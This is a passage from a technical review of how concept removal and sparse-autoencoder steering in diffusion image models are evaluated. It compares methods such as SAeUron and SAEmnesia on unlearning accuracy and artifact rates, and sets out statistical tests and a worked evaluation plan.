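- Other-domain concepts kept: the share of images in which it finds the right style. (If the method removes a style, the two domains swap roles.)

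The next table gives results, in percent, for removing objects. ESD and UCE are the weight-changing methods described in the first section. SalUn retrains selected weights so that prompts for the removed object produce some other object.

| Method | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |

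Papers often rank methods by the average of the three scores. With perfect classifiers, a method that did nothing would score 0, 100 and 100, an average of 67. ESD averages 64 and UCE 56, so both rank below leaving the model unchanged, although someone who needs the horses removed would probably prefer either method to doing nothing.

A bigger problem is that a ruined picture can pass the first test. After ESD removes an object, its images often contain no identifiable object, only textures that resemble waves or foliage. The classifier must assign a label, so it assigns "Sea" or "Trees", and the benchmark counts a successful removal. ESD scores poorly at removing the sea itself, probably because the leftover texture still looks like waves. SalUn's images keep the outline of some object, and their most common labels are spread over 11 classes.

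The other two accuracies can detect severe damage, because a classifier won't recognise a cat that has dissolved into grey, but they can miss a grey patch beside a recognisable cat. Both are also computed on prompts that don't mention the target, so they leave out the images where the removal acts most strongly.

### Scaling a feature below zero

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained one SAE for objects and one for styles, each on activations from a single block of Stable Diffusion across all 50 denoising steps. To find the features for an object such as a horse, they ranked features by the same difference of shares as RIEBench, comparing horse prompts with other prompts. On average, about two features per object passed their threshold.

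During generation, SAeUron changes the strength $z_i$ of each selected feature to

$$z_i'=\gamma\,\mu_i\,z_i\quad\text{wherever}\quad z_i>m_i,$$

and leaves it alone elsewhere. Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's average strength on images of the concept at that step, $m_i$ is its average over all the validation images, and $\gamma$ is a negative multiplier.

For example, suppose a horse feature has strength 3 at some position, its average on horse images is 2, and $\gamma=-20$. The new strength is $-20\times2\times3=-120$. Setting the feature to zero would remove its whole contribution by moving the activation 3 units along the feature's direction. This edit moves it 123 units, 41 times as far. When the model runs normally, active features are positive, so the later layers never receive anything like −120.

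Cywiński and Deja describe $\mu_i$ as a normalisation, but the formula multiplies by it. If an SAE represents a concept twice as strongly, both $\mu_i$ and $z_i$ double, so the new strength is four times as large. Multipliers from different SAEs therefore can't be compared directly.

A multiplier of −1 worked for every style. Objects needed much stronger multipliers, from −5 to −30, which Cywiński and Deja tuned separately for each object. Six of the 20 objects ended up at −30, the limit of the range searched, so a stronger multiplier might have scored better on them.

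Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, fine-tuned an existing SAE to give each concept a single feature. They used labels taken from the prompts and added the loss $-\log\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is the designated feature's value before the sparsity step and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss is small when the feature is strongly active on images of its concept. With only one feature to scale, the search for good settings shrinks from 210 combinations per concept to seven. They gave this loss a weight of 3; at a weight of 10, the model produced completely white images.

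SAEmnesia's multipliers for objects average −6.6, compared with about −21 for SAeUron, but its edits may be just as strong because its training makes the designated feature more active. For example, a multiplier of −20 with $\mu_i=z_i=1$ and a multiplier of −5 with $\mu_i=z_i=2$ both give a strength of −20.

On the benchmark, SAEmnesia removes 94.7 percent of targets and keeps 91.4 percent of other objects and 88.5 percent of styles. For the paper's example pictures, Cassano and colleagues used a milder setting, with a multiplier of −1 applied only in the last 25 steps, "to reduce artifacts".

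SAeUron's reported scores differ between papers. Cywiński and Deja report 84.2 percent of targets removed and 76.8 percent of styles kept. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, report 78.8 percent removed and 95.6 percent kept. Their weaker removal and better preservation would fit a milder intervention strength. The 19-point difference in styles kept is larger than most of the gaps between competing methods.

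### How often removal leaves artifacts

None of these scores measure blotches, but *Look But Don't Touch* (Cassano et al., June 2026) counts them for four methods. The first two are SAeUron and SAEmnesia. The third is G-SAE, a supervised SAE method for language models that Cassano and colleagues adapted to images. The fourth uses the SAE that Surkov and colleagues trained on SDXL Turbo. The last two methods add a multiple of the concept's direction to the activation instead of scaling the feature.

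To see what removal does inside the network, they generated one image per object with and without the removal and compared the activations at the positions where the SAE detected the object. For removal at the median strength, the table shows the share of individual activation values and the share of activation vector lengths that fell outside the undisturbed model's range. The last column shows the artifact rate.

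| Method | Numbers out of range | Lengths out of range | Artifact rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SAE on SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

With no concept removed, the artifact rate was 2 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1 percent for SDXL Turbo, each measured on 1,020 images. Undisturbed activations had lengths of around 100, while some steered ones reached 1,000.

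The artifact rates come from a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B. It is instructed to flag the mostly uniform pictures mentioned earlier, as well as any picture with a large grey, white or black patch that doesn't match its surroundings, or a faint silhouette on a flat background. It is also instructed to pass any picture with rich, consistent content, "even if abstract, noisy, or heavily stylized". The rate therefore covers the defects that removing an object typically leaves behind, but not noise or bad anatomy.

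In the comparison with human annotators described earlier, the judge was too strict with the unmodified model's images, flagging 10 percent where people flagged none. With SAEmnesia's images it was far too lenient. The majority of the 18 annotators found artifacts in 90.7 percent of them, and the judge flagged only 39.5 percent. Taking the people as correct, it passed 90 percent of clean images, and the formula from the section on single images gives the share of damaged ones it caught:

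$$r=\frac{0.395-0.10\times0.093}{0.907}\approx0.43.$$

So the judge missed more than half of the damage on these images. It must have caught a larger share on the full benchmark, perhaps because the damage was more obvious. It flagged 49.8 percent of SAEmnesia's images there and 2 percent of unmodified ones, and with $r=0.43$ the true artifact rate would be 117 percent, which is impossible. If its false alarm rate stayed at 2 percent, at least 49 percent of SAEmnesia's images were damaged, and the true figure could be much higher.

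Removing nudity from the photorealistic Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave an even worse result. When SAEmnesia scaled one feature, the judge flagged 98 percent of the images, although FID on ordinary COCO prompts was 14.72, close to the original model's 14.04.

### Replacing patches instead of scaling features

Cassano and colleagues then kept the SAE as a detector and dropped the scaling. At each step, their method marks every position where a feature for the concept exceeds its average strength, along with the neighboring positions. It then replaces each marked activation with one drawn at random from the unmarked positions of the same image. In an image of a horse in a field, for example, activations from the field replace those from the horse. If the detector marks the whole image, the method uses random noise instead.

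Each cell in the table gives the result for the original method and then for patch replacement, in percent.

| SAE | Artifact rate | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0 → 16.3 | 87.2 → 85.4 | 85.6 → 81.1 | 74.1 → 86.6 |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8 → 15.5 | 94.7 → 91.4 | 91.4 → 91.9 | 88.5 → 98.0 |
| G-SAE | 43.1 → 22.5 | 78.1 → 94.0 | 96.1 → 96.1 | 95.6 → 95.9 |
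| SDXL Turbo | 61.0 → 8.0 | 13.9 → 14.4 | 85.6 → 86.1 | – |

With the first two SAEs, replacement lowers the target removal rate by two or three points, too little to explain the drop of more than 30 points in the artifact rate. With G-SAE, replacement removes more targets and causes fewer artifacts. These comparisons nearly meet the standard of equal effect.

The SDXL Turbo row needs more caution. Neither method removes much there, and the original method spoils 61 percent of the images while the classifier still finds the object in 86 percent. Cassano and colleagues edited the block that Surkov and colleagues associate with colour and style, so removing an object there is unlikely to work well. The artifact rate after replacement may be low partly because replacing patches in that block has little effect.

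People also preferred the results of replacement. In a second study, 26 people compared SAEmnesia's pictures with and without replacement on 47 pairs, giving 1,183 judgments. They favoured replacement in 95.5 percent of the 927 judgments where they had a preference. The published interval, 93.9 to 96.6 percent, is probably too narrow for so few pairs, but SAEmnesia without replacement came out ahead on only two of them. In 231 judgments, about a fifth of the total, people rated both pictures bad.

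Replacement has no multiplier to tune, but the margin around the detected object works similarly. With SAeUron's features and no margin, the method removed only 49.1 percent of targets and kept 98.0 percent of styles. A margin of one position raised removal to 85.4 percent and lowered the styles kept to 86.6 percent. Cassano and colleagues use a margin of one position throughout and don't report artifact rates for other margins.

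### Do out-of-distribution activations cause the artifacts?

Cassano and colleagues draw a general conclusion from these results. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Removing a concept by strong scaling produces out-of-distribution activations.
2. Those activations cause the artifacts.
3. The same SAE features, used only to locate the concept, allow a much cleaner removal, so the detection was sound.
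4. SAE features are therefore good at detecting concepts and poor at controlling them.

The first premise is well supported at the strengths tested. The evidence comes from only 20 images per method, but the activations were ten times their usual length, and a difference that large is hard to dispute.

The second premise, that being out of range ruins the pictures, is less secure. If it were true, the methods that go out of range most often should have the most artifacts. But measured by length, G-SAE is out of range 99.5 percent of the time and has the lowest artifact rate of the four. The share of individual numbers out of range predicts artifacts better. G-SAE has the lowest share and SDXL Turbo the highest, and only SAeUron and SAEmnesia, which differ by 0.4 points, are in the wrong order. Neither pattern is strong evidence, though, because there are only four methods, tested on two different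 image models.

The length measure may be a poor one because it records whether an activation has left the normal range but not by how much. Suppose undisturbed activations of 1,280 numbers have lengths between 95 and 105. Adding a push of 50 at right angles to an activation of length 100 gives a length of 112, so every activation pushed this way counts as out of range. If the push is spread evenly, it changes each number by only 1.4, while a typical number has a size of 2.8. Most of the individual numbers stay in range, and the later layers might still work normally. A better test would plot the artifact rate against the distance from the normal range for each image.

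Patch replacement puts real activations in place of distorted ones, and most of the artifacts disappear. This is more impressive because the margin makes the replaced area wider than the area that scaling changes. But replacement isn't a direct test of the second premise, because it changes several things at once. It fills the gap with plausible background, whereas scaling pushes the activation away from "horse" without specifying what should be there instead. It also leaves the rest of the image untouched, whereas in Cassano and colleagues' account, SAeUron and SAEmnesia replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which could itself do damage. (Cywiński and Deja disagree, writing that SAeUron preserves the error term.) Reconstruction can't be the whole explanation, because replacement also helped with G-SAE and the SDXL Turbo method, which keep the original activation.

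Some artifacts also survive replacement. Compared with the 2 percent of the unmodified model, it eliminates about three quarters of the extra artifacts with SAeUron and half of them with G-SAE. The results for single objects, here with SAeUron's features, vary enormously:

| Object removed | Artifact rate, scaling | Artifact rate, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 98.0% | 3.9% |
| Cats | 88.2% | 27.5% |
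| Bears | 74.5% | 5.9% |
| Dogs | 56.9% | 52.9% |
| Humans | 31.4% | 31.4% |

With 51 images per object, the improvement for dogs is two images. If the inserted activations are real, something else must be ruining these pictures. Cassano and colleagues attribute this kind of variation to the quality of the detection, which is plausible. A detector that marks most of the picture would leave only a few patches of background to fill the rest, and one that marks all of it would trigger the random noise. But if detection fails for dogs and humans, the third premise doesn't hold for every concept.

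Another possibility is that the replacement activations are normal individually but in the wrong places, like a patch of sky in the middle of a lawn. Cassano and colleagues found that these activations are distributed much like all the others in the image, but they compared activations without regard to position, so they would have missed an odd arrangement.

The table for single objects also casts doubt on the multiplier as the explanation. SAeUron's published multiplier is −10 for birds and −30 for bears, yet birds had far more artifacts. This doesn't refute the second premise, because the size of the push also depends on how active the features are. However, nobody has reported the size of the push for each object.

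To separate these explanations, one could run the model with the SAE's reconstruction and no removal, push activations equally far in a random direction, or scale the feature and then shrink the result back to its original length. If the artifacts remained after the shrinking, excess length wouldn't be the cause. Cassano and colleagues tried filling the marked positions with random noise. Without a margin, this lowered the average of the three accuracies only slightly, from 90.95 to 89.86 percent. They report only accuracies for the noise version, but its artifact rate would have helped test the second premise.

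The conclusion also goes further than the evidence because developers tuned the multipliers to remove the concept, using scores that didn't count artifacts. A weaker setting might have removed nearly as much with far less damage. The evidence is mixed. Cassano and colleagues show that weak multipliers leave horses partly visible, but SAEmnesia reports fairly stable accuracies across the whole range tested when all objects shared one multiplier. A plot of artifact rate against targets removed would settle the question.

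Even if scaling fails at every useful strength, that finding would apply only to removal. An activation that grows from a length of 100 to 1,000 has been pushed by about ten times its original length, whereas the strongest push in *D-Scope* was 1.5 times the typical length and many of its edits used less. The results give good reason not to remove objects by extreme negative scaling, but they provide little evidence about whether a gentle push can turn a dress red.

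### Harm to related concepts

Scaling a feature affects every concept it helps represent. If cats and dogs share a feature for furry animals, removing dogs with a large negative multiplier also changes the activations in pictures of cats. According to Kim and colleagues, such sharing is common in ordinary SAEs because their training rewards accurate reconstruction, not the separation of concepts. Training with labels doesn't necessarily prevent it. SAeUron's most active feature for cats was also its most active one for dogs at ten denoising steps, and the number of steps with this overlap was still ten after SAEmnesia's training.

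The damage is easiest to see when the concept being removed is a combination, such as dogs in a cartoon style, and the model should still be able to draw other dogs and other cartoons. Kim and colleagues tested this case with a new method, SAEParate, which trains the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to give different combinations different patterns of features.

| Method | Combination removed | Other objects in that style kept | Same object in other styles kept | Unrelated images kept |
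|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.4 | 4.9 | 14.7 | 84.4 |
| SAeUron | 63.0 | 17.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0 | 59.6 | 11.2 | 54.6 |
| SAEParate | 94.1 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 98.8 |

ESD removes nearly the whole style along with the dogs. SAeUron mostly damages the style, while SAEmnesia mostly damages the object. SAEParate does much better on every measure, but it had an advantage because its training labels were the same kind of combinations that the test uses. SAEmnesia wasn't designed for combinations, so Kim and colleagues had to adapt it.

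The harm also accumulates as more concepts are removed. SAEmnesia reports that after nine objects were removed one after another, the average of the two preservation accuracies fell to 60.9 percent for its own method and 48.4 percent for SAeUron.

Methods that change the weights cause similar problems. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 79 everyday objects. It combined each object with sizes, colours and materials, as in "small red metallic chair", to make 5,056 prompts, and used four images per prompt. CLIP and three vision-language models checked whether the requested thing was in the image.

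The unmodified model correctly drew the concepts meant to be kept about 92 percent of the time. After removal, the success rate fell to between 53 and 68 percent, depending on the method and the checker. The drop was largest for concepts close to the target. For instance, after "blue couch" was removed, none of the modified models could draw a blue chair. Removal was also incomplete, as the targets still appeared in 23 to 35 percent of the images generated from prompts for them.

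UCE preserved the most in this test, at 65 to 68 percent, compared with 53 to 56 percent for ESD. On UnlearnCanvas, though, UCE preserved fewer objects than ESD (39 against 56 percent). How precise a method appears can therefore depend on which concepts the benchmark contains.

Saha and colleagues also found a side effect that measuring accuracy on single objects would miss. Their prompts named two objects and gave an attribute to the removed one, as in "a blue couch and a potted plant". As measured with CLIP, the attribute spread to the other object in about 35 percent of images from the unmodified model and in 52 to 61 percent after removal. In one example, the prompt described a wooden bench, and the model with benches removed drew a wooden bird. In the garden scene, a model that can't draw dresses might similarly turn the woman's hat green.

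Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, tested concepts that merely look like the target or appear in similar settings. After removing guns, they prompted the model for phones, cameras and umbrellas. After removing tench, a freshwater fish, they prompted it for dolphins, whales and goldfish. The table gives the share of images in which the camera or the goldfish still appeared. Their own method, TICoE, and Co-Erasing both use reference pictures of the target as well as text. The last column gives the CLIP score on ordinary COCO prompts after removing guns.

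| Method | Cameras kept | Goldfish kept | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 92.5% | 98.2% | – |
| ESD | 68.3% | 75.9% | 0.302 |
| UCE | 87.3% | 59.6% | 0.312 |
| Co-Erasing | 39.7% | 48.2% | 0.304 |
| TICoE | 92.1% | 96.3% | 0.304 |

When guns are the target, Co-Erasing and TICoE have the same CLIP score, but one also erases more than half of the cameras and the other almost none. Li and colleagues explain that most COCO prompts have little to do with guns, so the damage hardly affects the average score. FID on COCO has the same weakness. The obvious remedy is to list concepts close to the target in advance and test them separately.

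TICoE's own test is small, with six neighbouring concepts and, judging by the percentages, some 50 to 60 images for each. The team that designed TICoE to protect such neighbours also chose which ones to test, so its near-perfect scores need confirmation on neighbours that someone else picks. The test also counts a camera as kept if it is recognisable, even if it has a grey smear across the lens.

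## Deciding whether quality is still acceptable

The limit on acceptable quality loss has to come from a comparison or from how people will use the images, because no metric's values have a fixed meaning. FID depends on the number of images, and an SSIM that is normal for one editing model would be alarming for another. A grey smear in one picture out of fifty might not matter to a researcher who wants to know what a feature does, but it would matter to a shop that publishes every picture unchecked.

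### Where a limit can come from

One option is to require the edited model's score to stay close to the unedited model's. MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses this approach in MLPerf, a benchmark of how fast hardware runs AI models. Companies may speed up SDXL, for example by using less precise arithmetic, as long as the images stay about as good. To set the limits, MLCommons ran the full-precision model on several vendors' hardware with 5,000 COCO prompts and averaged the scores. A valid entry must have an FID within 2 percent of the average FID (23.01 to 23.95) and a CLIP score within 0.2 percent of the average CLIP score (31.69 to 31.81). It must meet both limits because a company could improve one score at the expense of the other.

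An FID that is too low also fails. This makes sense when the goal is to leave the output unchanged, but an intervention is meant to change it, so a band this narrow would reject many successful edits.

Reviewers also look at ten randomly chosen images per entry and disqualify the entry if even one is pure noise or shows something quite different from its prompt. This check catches a broken model but often misses a rare fault. If 5 percent of the images were ruined, all ten would look fine about 60 percent of the time ($0.95^{10}$).

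For video models, MLCommons (2026) requires at least 99 percent of the reference model's score, which means 69.77 when the reference scores 70.48. That score is the average of six measures, so a model could still pass if one measure fell by more than four points and the other five held steady.

A limit can also be based on how much results vary by chance. *Exit on Tool Arrival in Speculative Agent Loops* (2026), which studies AI agents that use software tools, ran comparisons that shouldn't show a difference and used the largest difference it found as its limit. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) justified its limit partly by the typical variation between random seeds.

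The weakness of this approach is that the noise in an experiment has little to do with what matters to a viewer. At an artifact rate of 2 percent, the standard error is 1.4 points with 100 images and 0.14 with 10,000, so a limit of two standard errors would be ten times as lenient in the smaller study. The distance between images from two seeds doesn't shrink with more images, but it is far too generous a limit on how much an intervention may change an image, because a new seed replaces the woman and the garden.

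*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) allows a quality loss of up to half the advantage that an established method has over a simpler one, or twice the standard error of the pretrained model's score, whichever is larger. A new method therefore has to keep at least half of that advantage, unless the measurement is too noisy to detect a loss of that size.

A rewritten prompt is a natural standard for fidelity, because steering is a poor way to make a dress red if it produces more artifacts than adding "red" to the prompt. The same standard is too lenient for preservation, because rewriting the prompt changes the dress's surroundings much more than steering does.

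The most direct approach is to ask how much quality loss users can tolerate. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the limit as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, and recommends a smaller one where mistakes have serious consequences. Suppose an app shows four images per request, and artifacts occur independently in each image. If 2 percent of images have artifacts, 8 percent of requests include at least one damaged image, and if 5 percent do, 19 percent of requests are affected. Users who pick their favourite of the four would hardly notice the increase, since all four are rarely damaged at once. A shop that publishes all four would have more than twice as many faulty sets at 5 percent as at 2 percent. Medical regulators also have to set such limits for new drugs, and the European Medicines Agency says that no single rule can cover every clinical situation.

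Someone interpreting a model can accept much more damage. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) lists better interpretability among the practical advantages that can justify a slightly worse model, and an experiment on a single feature doesn't have to produce usable pictures. If a third of the pictures have blotchy fabric but the dress is recognisably red in nearly all of them, the experiment has still shown what the feature does. The damage only has to be too small to explain the result. It isn't small enough if a classifier stops recognising a horse because the whole picture is ruined, or if adding a random vector of the same length turns as many dresses red.

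### Curves and combined scores

A plot of target effect against quality loss shows the two separately. If one method loses less quality at every level of effect, it will do better on any score that rewards effect and penalises quality loss, provided each method can use its best setting. If the curves cross, someone has to decide how much quality loss a given gain in effect is worth. With a combined score, that decision is made in advance, when the weights are chosen.

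To the usual UnlearnCanvas average of targets removed, other objects kept and styles kept, Cassano and colleagues added the share of images without artifacts, and called the result the Global Average. For SAeUron, the original average is

$$\frac{87.16+85.57+74.14}{3}=82.29,$$

and with an artifact rate of 57.0 percent the new one is

$$\frac{87.16+85.57+74.14+(100-57.0)}{4}=72.47.$$

The last row of the table is a calculation for a method that changes nothing, assuming perfect classifiers and the unmodified model's artifact rate.

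| Method | Average of three | Artifact rate | Global Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEmnesia | 91.51 | 49.8% | 81.18 |
| G-SAE | 89.94 | 43.1% | 81.69 |
| SAeUron | 82.29 | 57.0% | 72.47 |
| No change | 66.67 | 2.0% | 74.50 |

SAEmnesia leads on the first average and G-SAE on the second. The lead changes when artifacts get about 19 percent of the weight, and the Global Average gives them 25 percent only because it has four equally weighted terms. When Cassano and colleagues replace patches instead of scaling features, G-SAE leads on the first average and SAEmnesia on the second.

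SAeUron also drops below doing nothing, which removes no horses at all. An average allows this because a high value on one term can make up for a complete failure on another. A harmonic mean is stricter. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, a method that fine-tunes a model to remove concepts, use

$$H=\frac{2EF}{E+F},$$

where $E$ is the share of images without the target and $F$ is a fidelity score that combines FID and CLIP score, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A method that changes nothing has $E=0$ and therefore $H=0$.

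The choice of rescaling can determine which method ranks higher. Suppose method A removes 95 percent of targets with an FID of 16, and method B removes 85 percent with an FID of 14. Assume that $F$ depends only on FID, and that an FID of 10 gives $F = 1$.

| FID that counts as 0 | $F$ for A and B | $H$ for A | $H$ for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.93 and 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

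With the narrow range, a difference of two FID points outweighs ten points of removal. With the wide range, it hardly counts.

Readers can't check such a score without the exact rescaling, and Fu and colleagues' published numbers are hard to reconcile with their formula. The table shows three versions of their method on everyday objects. The last column is the value of $F$ that would give the published $H$ under the formula.

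| Version | Target still present | FID | CLIP score | Published $H$ | Implied $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.0% | 13.5 | 30.9 | 90.1 | 0.82 |
| Without the adversarial loss | 7.8% | 13.6 | 31.0 | 70.2 | 0.57 |
| Without the preservation loss | 0.0% | 20.3 | 25.5 | 75.1 | 0.60 |

The first two versions have almost the same FID and CLIP score, so $F$ should be almost the same. With $F=0.82$, the second version would get an $H$ of about 87 instead of 70. Averaging over ten objects can't explain a gap that large. The separate columns are more informative here than the score that Fu and colleagues call their primary metric.

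Simple averages also hide failures. Baker averages the share of targets removed and the accuracy on other objects, because pure noise would maximise the first and an unchanged image would maximise the second. Noise and no change both score 0.5. CASL also scores within 0.02 of 0.5 in all four of Baker's tests, although its images had clearly changed, with FIDs of 48 to 172 against the unedited images. SAeUron's features had the best average (0.960, compared with 0.911 for Baker's own) but a worse FID (15.1, compared with 10.4).

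Another approach is to set a minimum for one quantity and maximise the other. In their style-suppression experiments, Xu and colleagues required the average accuracy on other styles and on objects to be at least 90 percent, then chose the SAE that suppressed the target style most. On SANA-Sprint, the chosen SAE reached 53.8 percent suppression. With a minimum of 80 percent, they would have chosen a different SAE, which reached 79.2 percent. This rule at least makes explicit how much damage is acceptable. Xu and colleagues note that they chose the SAEs using the same data they report, so the figures for the chosen SAEs are probably somewhat too high.

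### Testing whether the loss is small enough

Suppose a study finds 2 damaged images among 100 unedited ones and 5 among 100 edited ones. The 95 percent interval for the rise runs from −2 to +8 percentage points, so the difference isn't statistically significant. This doesn't show that the edit is harmless, because a rise of 8 points would also fit the data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns against treating a non-significant result as proof of no difference, since it may only mean that the sample was too small.

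Researchers can use a non-inferiority test to check whether the loss in image quality is smaller than a margin fixed beforehand. The null hypothesis is that the loss is at least as large as the margin. In practice, they compute the 95 percent confidence interval for the loss and check that its upper end is below the margin.

With 1,000 images in each set, the same rates of 2 and 5 percent give a standard error of

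$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times0.98}{1000}+\frac{0.05\times0.95}{1000}}=0.0082.$$

The interval is $3\pm1.96\times0.82$, or about 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the edit passes a margin of 5 and fails a margin of 3. The interval also excludes zero, which indicates that the edit raises the artifact rate, but an edit can do some harm and still be acceptable. Someone who chose the margin after seeing the interval could make the edit pass or fail at will.

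**Pairing by seed.** This calculation assumes two independent sets. If each edited image has an unedited counterpart, what matters is how often the members of a pair differ. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the edited image is damaged, and $c$ the number in which only the unedited one is. The rise is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With 20 damaged unedited images and 50 damaged edited ones, the interval depends on the overlap.

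| Pairs with both images damaged | $b$ | $c$ | 95% interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0 | 1.9 to 4.1 points |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 1.6 to 4.4 points |
| 1 (about what chance would give) | 49 | 19 | 1.4 to 4.6 points |

Pairing narrows the interval when the same seeds tend to fail with and without the edit. The estimate is 3 points in every row, so the edit could not meet a margin of 3 however much the failures overlapped. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* compares paired proportions with the exact McNemar test, which uses only $b$ and $c$. That test checks for any difference, so a non-inferiority claim still needs the interval.

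When each prompt is run with several seeds, the resulting images are not independent, because one difficult prompt can ruin all of them. Treating them as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow. *ETA* handles a similar problem by resampling whole tasks, and the equivalent here is to resample prompts together with all their seeds.

The judge's mistakes can also change whether an edit passes. If the judge flags only 80 percent of damaged images and no undamaged ones, the true rise is the reported rise divided by 0.8. The interval of 1.4 to 4.6 points becomes 1.7 to 5.8, so the edit no longer passes a margin of 5.

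### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Benchmark or test set | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the requested change happen? | Similarity between the edited region and the target phrase | Xu and colleagues' 1,000 edits | Can rise even if the fabric is blotchy |
| Is the concept gone? | Share of images in which a classifier no longer finds it | UnlearnCanvas | Ruined pictures count as successes |
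| Are single images damaged? | Artifact rate from people, or from a model judge checked against people | SalArt-VQA, for testing the judge | Contains few of the blotches that interventions cause |
| Did the rest of the picture stay the same? | LPIPS outside a mask | Xu and colleagues' 1,000 edits | Small but severe flaws, and errors in the mask |
| Does the whole set still look realistic? | Fréchet distance with Inception and DINOv2 features | COCO captions | Rare damage, and bias in small samples |
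| Did variety survive? | Average distance between seeds of one prompt | No standard set for interventions | Images ruined in different ways count as varied |
| Does the image follow the rest of its prompt? | Checks of objects, counts, colours and positions | GenEval | Artifacts |
| Did related concepts suffer? | Share of images that still show each neighbour | The 5,056 prompts of Saha and colleagues | Neighbours that nobody thought to list |

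### Planning an evaluation of the red dress

One experiment can serve both a researcher who wants to know whether the feature controls redness and a developer who wants to offer the red-dress edit in an app that shows four versions of each picture.

The developer first sets the limits. At least 80 percent of dresses must turn red. The artifact rate must not rise by 3 points or more, because a rise from 2 to 5 percent would mean that nearly one request in five includes a damaged picture. The woman may become a different person in fewer than 5 percent of images. The average LPIPS distance outside the dress must be less than half of what a rewritten prompt causes. The artifact rate must not rise by 5 points or more in any single setting.

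The team writes 600 prompts for a woman in a dress of some colour other than red, with 120 in each of five settings: garden, street, beach, living room and stage. It sets aside 20 prompts per setting for tuning and keeps the other 500 for the test. The team has to split by prompt because running a tuning prompt with new seeds does not produce truly new data.

To choose one strength for every test picture, the team runs the tuning prompts with two seeds at each of Xu and colleagues' ten strengths, which takes 2,000 images. A model judge is good enough at this stage. The team picks the lowest strength that turns 85 percent of dresses red, a rate slightly above the requirement. Using one strength avoids the inflated results that come from picking the best strength for each picture. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) gives similar advice for margins and recommends splitting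 the sample if the data are used to help set the margin.

Each test prompt is run with four seeds, and each seed produces four images. One is unedited, one is edited, one has a random vector of equal length added in place of the edit, and one uses the rewritten prompt. With 500 prompts, that makes 8,000 images. All should come from the same machine and software, because MLCommons found that SDXL's output varies with both even when the starting noise is fixed. Before the full run, the team uses a few prompts to check that an edit strength of zero reproduces the unedited image.

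Three people separately look at each image without knowing which version it is, and record whether it is visibly damaged and what colour the dress is. At five seconds per rating, this round takes about 33 hours across all three raters. In a second round, they see each edited image beside its counterpart and judge whether both show the same woman. Software measures LPIPS outside a mask that covers the dress in both images. The team leaves out FID because 2,000 images per version are too few for a reliable value.

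**Compare each interval with its limit.** The team resamples the 500 prompts to get the intervals. The results here are invented.

| Quantity | Limit | Result (95% interval) | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresses that turned red | At least 80% | 86% (84 to 88) | Yes |
| Rise in artifact rate | Less than 3 points | 1.2 (0.1 to 2.3) | Yes |
| Images with a different woman | Less than 5% | 3.1% (2.1 to 4.1) | Yes |
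| LPIPS outside the dress, relative to the rewritten prompt | Less than 50% | 41% (39 to 43) | Yes |
| Rise in artifact rate in the worst setting (garden) | Less than 5 points | 6.0 (2.2 to 9.8) | No |

The edit has to pass every limit, so adding limits can't make it easier to pass by luck. Here, the entire rise in artifacts comes from gardens. They make up a fifth of the images, so a 6-point rise there averages out to 1.2 points overall. Xu and colleagues' style experiments show the same problem in real data. On Nitro, accuracy on other styles averaged 94.9 percent, well above their minimum, but fell to 77.8 percent when they suppressed pencil drawing.

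To show the worst cases, the report should include the results for each setting, every image that at least two raters marked as damaged, and the 20 images with the largest LPIPS outside the dress. Some prompts will look bad by chance. If 3.2 percent of images were damaged at random, about three of the 500 prompts would have two or more damaged images out of four. Rerunning the worst prompts with new seeds shows which failures repeat.

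On these results, the developer shouldn't offer the edit for garden scenes yet. A lower strength might fix the problem, but the team would have to test it on new prompts, because the old ones have now influenced the choice. If the random push turned only 1 percent of dresses red, the researcher can already conclude that the feature controls redness, and the damage in gardens is a reason to look at what else its direction changes in a green scene.
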